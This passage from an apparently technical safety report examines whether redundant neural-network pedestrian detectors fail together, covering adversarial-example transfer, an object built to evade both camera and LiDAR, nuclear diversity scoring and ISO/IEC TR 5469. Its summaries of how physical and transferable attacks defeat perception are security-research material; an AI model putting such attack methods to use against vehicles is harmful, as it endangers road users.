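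Another explanation is that different models have similar decision boundaries, the surfaces that divide the space of possible images into regions with different labels. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the boundaries of different models and found that they lie close together in any direction from an image, so a step that crosses one model's boundary will often cross the other's. They also found that adversarial examples fill a continuous region with about 25 dimensions, and that two regions of that size are likely to overlap.

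*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) raises two objections to the boundary account. First, closeness is symmetrical, so transfer should be too, but the two screenshot models illustrate that it is not. Second, two models with nearly the same boundaries should give the same wrong answer, yet attacks designed to produce a particular wrong answer transfer much less often than attacks that only need to cause some error.

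Evidence from hardened networks complicates the fragile-pattern account. Hardening should make a network rely less on fragile patterns, so attacks made on hardened networks should transfer poorly. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that attacks made on slightly hardened networks transfer far better than attacks made on ordinary ones, and that the advantage shrinks as the hardening gets stronger. Awad and colleagues' results fit this. *RobustBlack* (2024), however, found that hardened networks are worse starting points for attacks on ordinary targets. The strength of the hardening may explain the disagreement, since Awad and colleagues trained against very small changes, but this is unsettled.

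The two accounts lead to similar advice for designers. They are also compatible, because networks that rely on the same patterns will tend to put their boundaries in the same places. If both channels learn from the same kind of camera image, using a different architecture does not change the patterns in the data and changes the boundaries little, so we would expect results like those in the OPS column above. Tramèr and colleagues did construct cases in which attacks do not transfer, so the overlap is not inevitable.

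A different sensor should help more. A change to the pixels of a camera image has no equivalent in a LiDAR point cloud, and a LiDAR network learns its patterns from different data. Neither account gives a reason to expect an attack on the camera network to mislead the LiDAR network by accident. But an attacker could mislead both deliberately if a suitable physical object exists.

### One object that hides from camera and LiDAR

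Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, built an object that defeats both sensors' perception at once. Many developers of automated cars fuse camera and LiDAR data, and security researchers had widely regarded fusion as a general defence because they assumed nobody could attack every sensor at once. Stickers change an object's colour but not its shape, so they don't affect the LiDAR, and lasers aimed at the LiDAR had no demonstrated effect on camera networks. Cao and colleagues noticed that shape affects both, so they used a computer search to adjust the surface of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, until the car's software no longer detected it.

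Researchers tested three types of object in 100 recorded driving scenes with the fusion software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. The objects went undetected more than 91% of the time. An object made to evade one fusion algorithm also evaded another about 75% of the time, so running two algorithms side by side would have caught only about one in four of these objects.

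The effect also occurred in small-scale physical tests. A 3D-printed object went undetected in 107 of 108 frames from a LiDAR mounted on a real vehicle. In a miniature set-up with both sensors, it went undetected by both at 17 or 18 of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

These rates are high for two sensors that work on different physical principles, a difference for which the pair would earn credit under the BETAPLUS and Annex D questions. However, Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the car's perception software, gained for example by buying a car and reverse-engineering it. For software the attacker has never examined, the 75% figure is the better guide, though even that comes from systems with a lot in common.

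Adding a third sensor does not by itself prevent one attack from fooling all the sensors. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a study in which one kind of object, placed in the right positions, hid a vehicle from camera, LiDAR and radar together. A later paper, *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), concerns coordinated spoofing of camera and LiDAR.

A channel without a learned component might resist the altered cone better. The guarantee for Bansal and colleagues' LiDAR algorithm depends on an obstacle's height, and a cone with a dented surface is still about as tall. Nobody seems to have tested the algorithm against such a cone. The guarantee also assumes that the LiDAR works normally, and an object that interferes with the laser reflections, as in the three-sensor study, would break that assumption.

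### Why the beta factor has no fixed value

Hardware checklists rely on the unstated assumption that causes of failure such as heat, vibration and dust are not chosen to make both channels fail. This is also why a record of past failures can serve as a guide to future ones. The item in Annex D that comes closest to covering deliberate attacks is the question about access by personnel, which gives points for keeping people away from the equipment. That helps protect a relay, because a saboteur needs to get into the cabinet to damage it, but anyone who can put an object beside a road can affect a camera's input.

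The difference also appears in the mathematics. Write A(x) = 1 if detector A misses the pedestrian in image x, and 0 if it does not, and define B(x) in the same way. In ordinary use, the probability that both miss is an average over the images that occur:

P(both miss) = E[A(X) × B(X)]

An opponent who can choose the image replaces the average by a maximum over the set R of images that he can produce:

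max of A(x) × B(x) over all x in R

This maximum is 1 if R contains a single image that both detectors miss. In the earlier example, the two detectors with separate hard images both missed only 0.19 pedestrians per million and had a beta of 0.02%. If an opponent can produce one of those rare images, the pair fails every time he uses it. Real opponents do not always find such an image, so it matters how much effort and knowledge the search takes, which the beta factor does not measure.

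One could still try to include attacks in the average. Suppose somebody attacks a share q of all pedestrians, with changes that always fool detector A and transfer to detector B with probability s. Writing J for the joint miss rate without attacks,

P(both miss) = (1 − q) × J + q × s

The table starts from the earlier pair of detectors that struggle with the same images. Its values for s are the two ViT figures from Wang and colleagues, which are only illustrative because they come from labelling photographs.

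| Pedestrians attacked | Transfer rate s | A misses (per million) | Both miss (per million) | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 999 | 81 | 8.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.5% | 1,099 | 88 | 8.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.6% | 1,099 | 172 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.5% | 1,998 | 156 | 7.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.6% | 1,998 | 987 | 49% |

Beta for the same two detectors ranges from 8% to 49%, depending on two quantities that the attacker controls. In the fourth row, beta falls slightly although the pair misses almost twice as many pedestrians, because the attacks add proportionally more to A's own misses. The value of s also changes as attack methods improve. An assessor who measured it with I-FGSM would have had to replace the figure when OPS appeared, although neither network had changed.

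The overlap also depends on which model the attacks are made on. A tester who made attacks only on OS-Atlas would have put the overlap between the two screenshot models at 17% or less, while an opponent who started from UGround could reach 55%. Reporting the worst case avoids this underestimate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) defines the worst case for a pool of detectors as the highest risk to each one from attacks made on the others. It also defines a stricter version for an attacker who cannot build a model on the same underlying network as the target. Both measures count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, which excludes ordinary errors. The worst case in a pool is still only a lower limit on what an attacker outside it could achieve.

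### Training channels to resist the same attack

Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to make different ordinary errors, and other researchers have tried to make networks fail differently under attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) describes a method intended to shrink the region of adversarial examples shared by an ensemble's members, so that an attacker has fewer directions to choose from. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) reports a training method that made attacks transfer much less between members on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

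*DVERGE* (2020) trains each member of an ensemble to be vulnerable in a different way from the others. In a test with three members and 1,000 images that all three classified correctly, 3% to 6% of the altered images that fooled one member also fooled another. Used as a beta, that rate would fall well within the range in Annex D.

But each attack in the test targeted a single member. An opponent who knows that the system has three members will search for a change that fools all of them, and methods that attack several models at once are one of the six classes of attack in the review by Wang and colleagues. A low transfer rate shows that attacks on a single member rarely produce such a change, but the change may still be easy to find by searching for it directly.

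Defences in this field have a poor record once outsiders test them. Awad and colleagues report that early ones mostly worked by hiding the gradient, which an attacker uses to choose the next change, and that attacks tailored to the defence got around this. They cite a 2024 re-evaluation by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, who concluded that a defence named "Ensemble everything everywhere" had the same fault and was not robust. That defence differs from the three training methods above, so the result does not refute them, but it is a good reason to treat the 3% to 6% reported by the method's own developers as optimistic until someone else has attacked all the members together.

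Awad and colleagues consider adversarial training the most reliable defence at present, but it protects a single network. In their experiment, attacks made on hardened networks were the most effective against both hardened and unhardened networks. Hardening both channels may therefore bring their weaknesses closer together. Hardening only one doesn't obviously solve the problem, because an opponent could use these attacks without knowing which channel was hardened.

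### Safety score or security analysis?

A safety engineer could reasonably object that adversarial examples don't belong in a common-cause checklist. Every measurement above comes from a laboratory, a simulator or a researcher's own test, and none from an attack on a vehicle in service. Most of the attacks change pixels directly, which on a real car would require access to the camera's data. The physical attack by Cao and colleagues required full knowledge of the software, and an attacker who wanted to harm a car's occupants could use simpler methods, such as leaving a large dark object on an unlit road. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely unlikely to occur naturally, which would explain why ordinary test sets almost never contain them.

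On this view, sabotage of a neural network is like sabotage of a valve. Analysts leave arson out of the beta factor for two pumps because its frequency depends on people's motives, which vary with the site and the political situation. A security analysis, which covers who might attack, what they could gain and how to stop them, suits the problem better than a count of past failures.

The objection is right about the beta factor, because an invented attack rate would give a number with no evidence behind it, as the table above shows. Leaving attacks out of the score is sound as long as nobody reads the score as covering them. But a security analyst may make that mistake by relying on the safety engineer's conclusion. Researchers were already citing fused sensors as a defence against attacks on a single sensor before Cao and colleagues published their results, and the same argument is tempting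 for any pair of channels with a good diversity score.

Safety documents such as ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, are beginning to address adversarial inputs. For an assessor's checklist, it would be enough to say that credit for different architectures, teams or sensors should count only towards failures that arise by chance. If the security case also relies on the second channel, that channel needs its own evidence, from testers who know both channels and try to defeat them with one input.

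## How would the nuclear diversity score rate two neural networks?

Only nine of the 37 questions in Annex D concern diversity and redundancy. Nuclear engineers have a scoring method that covers only diversity, so an assessor who finds Annex D too coarse might try it on a pair of neural networks. A hypothetical pair of pedestrian detectors scores about 0.77 against a pass mark of 1.0, and adding a LiDAR to one of them can raise the score to 1.05. Neither score is good evidence of how often both detectors miss the same pedestrian, because most of the points come from the chips, the companies and the code, and no criterion concerns the training data.

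### Six kinds of diversity

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when a reading such as pressure or temperature leaves its safe range. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) explains that in the early systems, which were analog, engineers could usually attribute common-mode failures (an older name for common-cause failures) to slow processes such as corrosion. This was no longer true with software, because one programming mistake can be present in every channel from the first day.

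A policy for digital systems that the NRC's commissioners approved in 1993 requires applicants to analyze, using realistic assumptions, what would happen if a common-mode failure accompanied each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a diverse means of performing either the same function or a different one, with documented reasons why the same failure is unlikely to disable that means too.

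Preckshot's report, usually known by its number, NUREG/CR-6303, gives a method for this analysis. It describes six attributes of diversity:

- design, such as an analog system beside a digital one
- equipment, such as processors from different makers
- function, meaning different ways of protecting the reactor
- human, meaning different companies or teams
- signal, meaning different measured quantities
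- software, such as different algorithms or programming languages

Each attribute has several criteria, ranked from most to least effective, but Preckshot did not assign them numerical values. Applicants could not tell how much diversity the NRC would accept. According to the NRC's 2010 study, their analyses typically concluded that human diversity was the only attribute they could claim without much regulatory uncertainty. Knight and Leveson had already shown that using separate programmers does not guarantee that the resulting programs fail independently.

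The 2010 study, NUREG/CR-7007, leaves it to Preckshot's method to decide whether a system needs diversity. Its own question is how much is enough.

### The 25 criteria and their weights

The study keeps Preckshot's attributes with small changes. It splits the equipment attribute into manufacturer and logic processing equipment, and renames "human" as "life-cycle" and "software" as "logic". This gives seven attributes with 25 criteria. Appendix A assigns them two weights.

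The rank weight expresses how effective a criterion is compared with others in the same attribute. For the criterion in place r of N,

rank weight = (N − r + 1) / (1 + 2 + … + N)

so three criteria get 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and four get 4/10, 3/10, 2/10 and 1/10. The order comes from Preckshot, but the even spacing is an assumption.

The usage weight expresses how often designers chose an attribute. The researchers collected diversity strategies from nuclear plants abroad, the rail and chemical industries, and regulators' and researchers' position papers. They left out spacecraft and aircraft, whose designers have little room for extra equipment, and strategies that did not rely on diversity against common causes. For the 15 that remained,

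usage weight = number of uses / (15 × number of criteria one design can combine)

For example, the signal criteria have 39 uses, and a design can combine all three, so the weight is 39/45, or 0.867. The study adjusts the count for two attributes whose criteria exclude one another.

To score a system, an assessor adds the rank weights of the criteria it meets within each attribute, multiplies each sum by the usage weight and adds the seven results:

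score = (100 / 271) × Σ (usage weight × sum of rank weights met)

Before this division, the 15 strategies had a mean score of 271, with a spread of ±64. A score of 1.0 is therefore average, and the study uses it as the pass mark. The last column of the table shows how much each criterion adds to the final score.

| Attribute (usage weight) | Criterion | Rank weight | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|
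| Design (1.000) | Different technologies | 0.500 | 0.185 |
| | Different approaches within a technology | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| | Different architectures | 0.167 | 0.062 |
| Equipment manufacturer (0.250) | Different makers, fundamentally different designs | 0.400 | 0.037 |
| | Same maker, fundamentally different designs | 0.300 | 0.028 |
| | Different makers, same design | 0.200 | 0.018 |
| | Same maker, different versions of a design | 0.100 | 0.009 |
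| Logic processing equipment (0.644) | Different processing architectures | 0.400 | 0.095 |
| | Different versions of one architecture | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| | Different component integration | 0.200 | 0.048 |
| | Different data flow | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Function (0.600) | Different underlying mechanisms | 0.500 | 0.111 |
| | Different purpose, control logic or actuation | 0.333 | 0.074 |
| | Different response time | 0.167 | 0.037 |
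| Life-cycle (0.683) | Different design companies | 0.400 | 0.101 |
| | Different management teams in one company | 0.300 | 0.076 |
| | Different designers or programmers | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| | Different testers or installers | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| Signal (0.867) | Different quantities, different physical effects | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| | Different quantities, same physical effect | 0.333 | 0.107 |
| | Same quantity, separate set of similar sensors | 0.167 | 0.053 |
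| Logic (0.733) | Different algorithms and program architecture | 0.400 | 0.108 |
| | Different timing or order of execution | 0.300 | 0.081 |
| | Different runtime environments | 0.200 | 0.054 |
| | Different functional representations, such as languages | 0.100 | 0.027 |

The study also describes three ready-made combinations that it considers adequate. Strategy A combines an analog system with a digital one, Strategy B uses two digital technologies such as microprocessors and FPGAs, and Strategy C uses two kinds of microprocessor. All three include different functions and signals. With the weights in the table, they score about 1.40, 1.32 and 0.98, so Strategy C falls just short of the study's pass mark even though the study considers it adequate.

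### A reactor example

Appendix A works through the example of a pressurised water reactor whose protection system runs on microprocessors. The operator finds that if a common-cause failure disabled the system's logic just as a large coolant pipe broke, the reactor might exceed its safety limits. The protection system already has some diversity, since it can act through different mechanisms and measures different quantities by different physical effects. Including the credit these choices earn for different algorithms, it scores 152 before normalisation and 0.56 after.

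The operator then designs an analog backup with components from another company, which acts when the coolant level in the pressuriser indicates a leak. The pair scores 346, or 1.28. Most of the rise comes from the cross beside "different technologies", which is worth 0.90 by itself. The study's spreadsheet treats some criteria as consequences of others, so this cross fills in twelve more, from different processors to different testers. According to the study, designers should remove any automatic credit that does not apply to their design, for example if one company makes both systems.

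Appendix A also gives scores for two real designs. A typical Westinghouse system for accidents in which the control rods fail to drop, of a kind the NRC had approved, scores 1.07. A diverse actuation system (a backup that starts safety equipment) proposed for an American reactor scores 1.24.

### Scoring two pedestrian detectors

The example is an invented pair of neural networks that each detect pedestrians and can each apply the brakes. They have different architectures, come from different companies and use separate cameras of a similar kind. They run on different chips, made by two companies with unrelated processor designs.

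| Attribute | Criteria credited | Reason | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Different architectures | Two kinds of digital processor | 16.7 |
| Equipment manufacturer | Different makers, fundamentally different designs | Unrelated chips | 10.0 |
| Logic processing equipment | Different processing, integration and data flow | Follows from the chips | 45.1 |
| Function | None | Both find pedestrians and use the same brakes | 0 |
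| Life-cycle | Different companies, designers and testers | Separate developers | 47.8 |
| Signal | Separate set of similar sensors | One camera each | 14.5 |
| Logic | All four | Different networks, timing, runtime software and languages | 73.3 |
| **Total** | | | **207.4** |

Dividing 207.4 by 271 gives 0.77. The study's example of different "architecture" is a pair of microprocessors, so the design credit comes from the chips, and the difference between the networks counts under logic.

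Full credit for logic is generous. The criteria were written for programs whose algorithms people chose, but two networks with different architectures may have learned nearly the same function from the same images. With no credit for logic, the score would be 0.49.

Suppose the second company adds a LiDAR to its channel and keeps the camera. The channels then measure different quantities by different physical effects, which adds 0.16 and brings the pair's score to 0.93. To pass, the company also has to claim "different approaches within a technology", arguing that detecting people in a point cloud is a different approach from detecting them in a picture. This adds 0.12, for a total of 1.05.

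That reading is a stretch, because the study's example of a different approach is an FPGA beside a microprocessor, and the signal attribute already gives credit for the LiDAR. If a LiDAR replaced the camera, the pair would also lose the credit for similar sensors and miss the pass mark with a score of 0.99, although it would share less equipment than the pair that passes.

The pass mark of 271 is less certain than it should be, because Appendix A also gives the normalising figure as 259 and, in its spreadsheet instructions, as 286. The LiDAR pair has 284 points, so it scores 1.10 with the lower figure and 0.99 with the higher one. Two of the printed spreadsheet formulas also refer to the wrong cells, although the worked example is correct.

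### What the score leaves out

The two camera networks would score 0.77 whether or not their developers used the same training images, pretrained weights and labelling rules, because the criteria cover who designed, programmed and tested a system but not who collected its data.

The same gap allows two copies of one network to score well. If a company runs its detector on a graphics processor and an identical copy on an FPGA, with one camera for both, marking "different approaches" gives the pair a score of 0.83 through the automatic credits. An honest assessor would remove the credits for separate companies, designers and testers and for different algorithms. The pair would still score 0.55, about the same as the reactor protection system, even though both copies miss the same pedestrians.

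The reactor protection system earned its 0.56 in a very different way:

| Attribute | Reactor protection system | Two camera networks | Camera network and camera-LiDAR network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| Equipment manufacturer | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Logic processing equipment | 0 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Function | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Life-cycle | 0 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Signal | 72.2 | 14.5 | 57.8 |
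| Logic | 29.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| **Score** | **0.56** | **0.77** | **1.05** |

About 80% of the reactor system's points come from function and signal, which change what the system measures and how it responds. The camera pair gets about 93% of its points from processors, companies and code, but its two networks still receive nearly the same image. The reactor system's points seem to matter more for failures triggered by the input, but the total score adds both kinds together.

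The score also does not distinguish a learned second channel from a rule-based one. If the LiDAR channel used the verified algorithm from Bansal and colleagues' design instead of a neural network, the pair would get the same logic credit, since it already has the maximum. The algorithm's guarantee for obstacles above a certain height, which is the best reason to choose it, would not raise the score.

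Users of the study's method are supposed to start with the common-cause failures they fear and justify each criterion as a defence against one of them. Different chips are no defence against both networks misreading the same scene, and neither are different testers unless they bring different tests. An assessor who kept only the signal and logic credits for the camera pair would get 0.32. But that total could not be fairly compared with the pass mark, which is the mean of scores that counted every attribute.

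### What reviewers said in 2009

An NRC advisory subcommittee questioned the method while it was still a draft. Michael Waterman, who had developed the weights at the NRC, and Richard Wood of Oak Ridge, the study's first author, answered the members' questions. The transcript is available as NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee* (2009).

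Myron Hecht, a consultant to the subcommittee, came closest to the problem of training data. He described two versions of a program, written in different languages, that depend on the same database of parameters. The different languages might earn the pair enough points to cross a threshold, but a wrong value in the database would affect both versions. The case was realistic, since incorrect parameter values formed a peak in a chart of defects that Waterman had shown. A network's weights are parameters too, so two networks trained on the same mislabelled images are a more extreme case of the same problem.

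Wood agreed that different software would do little against such a failure, and pointed to the report's chapter on which kinds of diversity work against which causes. That chapter is useful to a careful engineer, but it does not affect the score. Hecht worried about this because people find a number compelling and may not read the chapter.

Dennis Bley, a member, objected that the usage weights count what designers have tried. He had trouble seeing "how that relates to any measure of goodness or effectiveness". Waterman answered that plants would have changed systems that did not work, and that the choices reflected engineering judgement and operating experience. But he had also said that diverse backups exist for unusual accidents and are seldom needed. If a backup has never been needed, the fact that the plant kept it is weak evidence that it would work.

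John Stetkar, another member, found a conflict between the two kinds of weight. "Different technologies" has the highest rank weight for design, but designers more often chose "different architectures", which has the lowest. The count in the published version is nine to three. Waterman explained that a completely different technology may cost too much. That is probably true, but it weakens the assumption behind the usage weights. They assume that engineers use an attribute often because it is effective, when engineers may also use it often because it is cheap.

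Stetkar also objected that the weights are the same for every kind of failure. Engineers addressing specific failure modes might judge that three of the seven attributes matter most, but the score would still weight all seven according to past practice in what he called "an amalgam of a mushy world." Wood largely accepted the limitation. He called the method a comparative tool rather than an absolute measure, and warned that the analysis was still subjective.

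Waterman's strongest defence was consistency. Engineers and NRC reviewers each bring their own judgement, and he wanted two reviewers of the same design to reach the same conclusion. John Sieber, a member who supported the work, saw no way for the staff to reach a conclusion without numbers, right or wrong. The argument is reasonable for reactors, where assessors largely agree on what "different algorithms" means. With neural networks, two reviewers could easily disagree, because the camera pair's score moves from 0.49 to 0.77 depending on the answer to that question alone.

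Bley also suggested scoring earlier designs that the NRC had not approved, to see whether they scored lower. The published appendix compares the pass mark only with the Westinghouse system and the proposed backup, which both score above it. Because these are good designs, the comparison cannot show that the score would catch a bad one. The equivalent check for learned components would be to score many pairs of networks, measure how often both networks in each pair fail on the same input, and see whether the score is related to that rate.

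### The NRC's guidance of 2024

Branch Technical Position 7-19 is the NRC staff's guidance for reviewing common-cause failure in digital systems. Revision 9, *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), accepts that the combinations in the 2010 study may be appropriate. But it notes that the scoring method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the only basis for claiming adequate diversity. Fifteen years after Bley asked for a comparison with weaker designs, a score above 1.0 is still supporting evidence at most. The score should be treated with more caution for neural networks than for microprocessors, because neural networks were not among the systems used to set the scoring weights.

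The guidance treats a common-cause failure from a latent design defect as an event beyond the plant's design basis, and does not use a beta factor for it. Traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such a failure is, but an engineer can still work out its consequences. Reviewers therefore look at how the whole plant would respond, not only at the electronics.

Redundant parts of a digital system may be vulnerable, according to the guidance, if they have any of the following:

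1. identical requirements or designs
2. identical copies of software
3. unidentified dependencies, unintended interactions or emergent behaviour

Two pedestrian detectors from different companies avoid the second condition. They probably meet the first, since both are required to find pedestrians. A shared dataset that neither company has disclosed would be an unidentified dependency, which is the third condition. The list is a better starting point for learned components than the 25 criteria because the third condition is broad enough to include training data. But the NRC wrote the list for digital control systems in general, so an assessor would have to decide what counts as a dependency between two networks.

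Diversity is no longer the only approach the NRC's policy allows. In 2023 the commissioners approved, with changes, a staff proposal to let applicants use risk estimates to show that a plant has enough layers of protection. The proposal included an option to have no diverse automatic backup. The regulations still require designers to use techniques such as functional diversity, to the extent practical, to prevent loss of the protection function.

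The industry had wanted more freedom. *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's association, proposes identifying the ways a control action could lead to harm, then scoring the measures that guard against each one. The required score depends on how much the risk would rise if the whole system failed. Diversity is one of the permitted measures. The proposal needs close examination because the association's members would save money by avoiding diverse backups, but scoring a defence against a particular failure would answer Stetkar's objection to fixed weights.

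For the two pedestrian detectors, the NRC's method of analysis is more useful than its score. An engineer would assume that both networks miss the same pedestrian, without first estimating how likely this is, and then work out what else could prevent a collision. This might be a LiDAR algorithm that brakes for any obstacle or a lower speed limit near crossings. If nothing else could prevent it, the pedestrian's safety depends on how rarely the two networks fail together.

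## What do the AI safety standards say about redundancy and diversity?

The newer documents on AI safety cover training data, for which the nuclear diversity score has no criterion. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on functional safety and AI, recommends eight kinds of diversity for redundant learned components, including different training data and separate labelling rules. It does not assign points to them or give a beta factor. Instead, the developer has to show through argument, tests and simulation that the channels do not fail together.

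### What the documents cover and whom they bind

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), applies to every industry. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and AI used to design safety functions. It is a technical report and contains no requirements, so a company cannot conform to it or violate it. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

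ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. A company must meet its requirements to claim conformity, but doing so is voluntary. ISO publishes the contents list and introduction for free and sells the rest.

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a planned series of three technical specifications that will cover the same subject as TR 5469 but will include requirements. A government or customer can make any of these documents binding by naming it in a law or contract.

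| Document | Status | Kinds of diversity | How to support independence | Numerical credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Published January 2024, advice only | Eight, all recommended | Argument backed by tests and simulation | None |
| PAS 8800 | Published December 2024, voluntary, due for revision | Redundancy patterns adapted from TR 5469; kinds need checking in the full text | Assurance argument for each project | None in the free pages; full text needs checking |
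| UL 4600 | Published, voluntary | Need checking in the full text | Safety case | No pass mark for acceptable risk |
| TS 22440 | In draft at the last recorded stage, April 2026 | Not yet public | Not yet public | Not yet public |

### When TR 5469 turns to voting networks

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes three ways to build a safe system around a learned component:

- A conventional backup takes over when a monitor detects an unsafe condition.
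- A supervisor keeps the component's output within limits known to be safe.
- A voter or aggregator combines the outputs of several learned components.

An earlier draft ranked the use of a backup, safe limits and voting between learned components in order of preference. According to *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, which Egawa and Mariani (2022) presented to an ISO/IEC workshop, voting was intended for cases with neither a backup nor safe limits. The published text drops that condition, and a note makes any one of the three sufficient.

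The draft's order seems better to me because a conventional channel is likely to share fewer of the first detector's misses than a second detector would. The published wording lets a designer choose two voting pedestrian detectors even if a verified LiDAR algorithm could stop the car, though it also allows designers to combine the three approaches.

### The eight kinds of diversity

Clause 10.2.4 recommends combining redundancy with diversity so that a mistake in development is less likely to affect every channel. Most of its eight kinds have a counterpart in the hardware checklists:

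| Kind of diversity in clause 10.2.4 | Nearest credit in a hardware checklist |
|---|---|
| Different teams | Separate people |
| Separate labelling rules | None |
| Different problem formulations | Separate requirements |
| Different training data | None |
| Diverse hardware | Different electronic technologies |
| Diversity of sensing | Different sensing principles |
| Diversity of self-checks | Different diagnostic tests |
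| Diversity of the AI technology itself | Different technology |

The two kinds with no counterpart matter because, in machine learning, the choice of training data replaces the written specification (clause 9.2.1).

In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review* (2022), Ladkin, a critic of the draft, cited a Cambridge group that obtained networks with different behaviour by changing the order of the same training data. But networks that behave differently do not necessarily fail separately, as Gottschalk and colleagues found with networks that used different random numbers.

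Using different labelling rules for each network protects against mistakes that careful checking cannot find. In one example from TR 5469, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in every image, and a third person relabels a random 10% of the images. This catches slips but not a flaw in the rules, such as the convention that counts a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist. A second network whose labellers followed different rules might not have that flaw.

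Different problem formulations give the channels different tasks that serve the same purpose. One network might draw a box around each pedestrian while the other marks every part of the image where the road is clear. If the first network missed a person in a bulky costume, the second could still leave the area they occupy unmarked.

The list doesn't rank the eight kinds, but the experiments suggest that some are much more effective than others. For Gottschalk and colleagues' networks, different views of an object lowered the correlation between errors much more than separate training data did. Diverse hardware is probably the least helpful kind against perception errors. Clause 9.4.4 cites research showing that temporary hardware errors seldom disturb deep neural networks. A developer could claim three of the eight kinds by using different chips, teams and self-checks, and still train both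 networks on the same images.

Clause 10.2.4 mentions "a multitude of metrics" for diversity but recommends none of them. It also leaves open whether such metrics are suitable for choosing members that make an ensemble more robust.

### Is independence argued or measured?

Under Clause 10.2.4, a developer may use "an analytical argument for freedom from common cause failures", but should base it on verification and validation, and demonstrate through simulation that the redundant networks have no common-cause failures.

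No test can demonstrate that joint misses never occur. A simulation without any shows only that they are rarer than some rate under the simulated conditions. Clause 10.2.5, on statistical evaluation, is worded more carefully. It accepts that testing cannot give a hard upper limit on an AI system's error rate, only a confidence interval for a given distribution of inputs. The clause does not discuss redundant pairs, but the same method works for them.

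Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss about 1,000 pedestrians per million. If they process 300,000 independent simulated pedestrians and never both miss the same one, the tester can say with 95% confidence that their joint miss rate is below 10 per million. That makes the beta factor at most about 1%, the lowest value that Annex D allows for sensors. The pair in the earlier example that did poorly on the same images would have produced about 24 joint misses in this test.

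Clause 10.2.5 also suggests including rare but dangerous events more often than they occur in service. This makes joint misses easier to find, but the tester has to correct for the oversampling because the joint miss rate rises with the share of hard images.

The simulator can also be a common cause of failure. If its programmers never thought of a pedestrian carrying a mattress, neither network will be tested on one, and a perfect result will not show that either can handle this case. Clause 9.4.3 of TR 5469 partly addresses the problem by recommending physical tests to validate the simulation and uncover unforeseen conditions.

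Clause 10.2.4 also lists N-version programming as a form of redundancy for neural networks, and describes it as training several models independently so that they are "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases". This is too optimistic. Knight and Leveson rejected this assumption for programs, and the experiments on networks contradict it more strongly. A developer who relied on this passage could treat separate training as evidence that the models fail independently, and skip the demonstration that the clause recommends.

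### What the annexes add

Annex A of TR 5469 comments on whether each software technique in part 3 of IEC 61508 applies to AI. It says that common-cause analysis of diverse software applies at system level. For diverse monitors and diverse redundancy, it suggests using several networks of different design that solve the same problem and vote, and advises considering diversity in the training data as well as in the algorithms. For the hardware, it extends diversity to the low-level software and the compiled instructions.

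The advice in Annex A of TR 5469 to analyse common causes formally covers only Class I AI technology, which can meet the existing functional safety standards. Class II technology cannot meet them directly, but the developer can compensate with other methods. Annex B's example of Class II is a neural network that interprets camera images for a car, so the advice does not formally cover the kind of network that most needs it.

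Annex B lists seven desirable properties for the car's camera network, and diversity is the only one assigned to all three stages: gathering data, training, and producing outputs. The annex also includes the question of what diversity means for deep learning and how to ensure enough of it, but leaves this unanswered because its detailed analysis covers only how to specify the data. The example also omits the car's LiDAR, radar and sensor fusion software, where an engineer would judge whether different sensors can compensate for one another.

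### Monitors and attacks

A redundant channel can also be a monitor that watches the main network. If the monitor uses AI too, then under clause 10.2.2 the developer should consider how independent it is from the main network when justifying the design. The clause does not specify how much independence is enough.

One of the monitors it describes uses a simpler "student" network, which learns from the main network's output and then helps predict how far to trust it. The student may be useful for estimating confidence, but it is less suited to being an independent check because it learns the main network's mistakes as well.

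Clause 8.5.3 is more realistic about deliberate attacks than clause 10.2.4 is about redundancy. It warns that adversarial examples generally carry over between network designs, and that public collections of pretrained models make practical attacks likely. It also notes that developers often use ensembles as a defence, but that diversity does not always provide enough protection. Clause 10.2.4 neither repeats nor cites this warning, so a designer who reads only that clause would miss it.

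Under the same clause, the developer should assess an attack's effect on safety before deciding on countermeasures. It may be reasonable to have none if the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers. This might apply to a machine that can hurt only its operator, but not to a car.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the assurance argument

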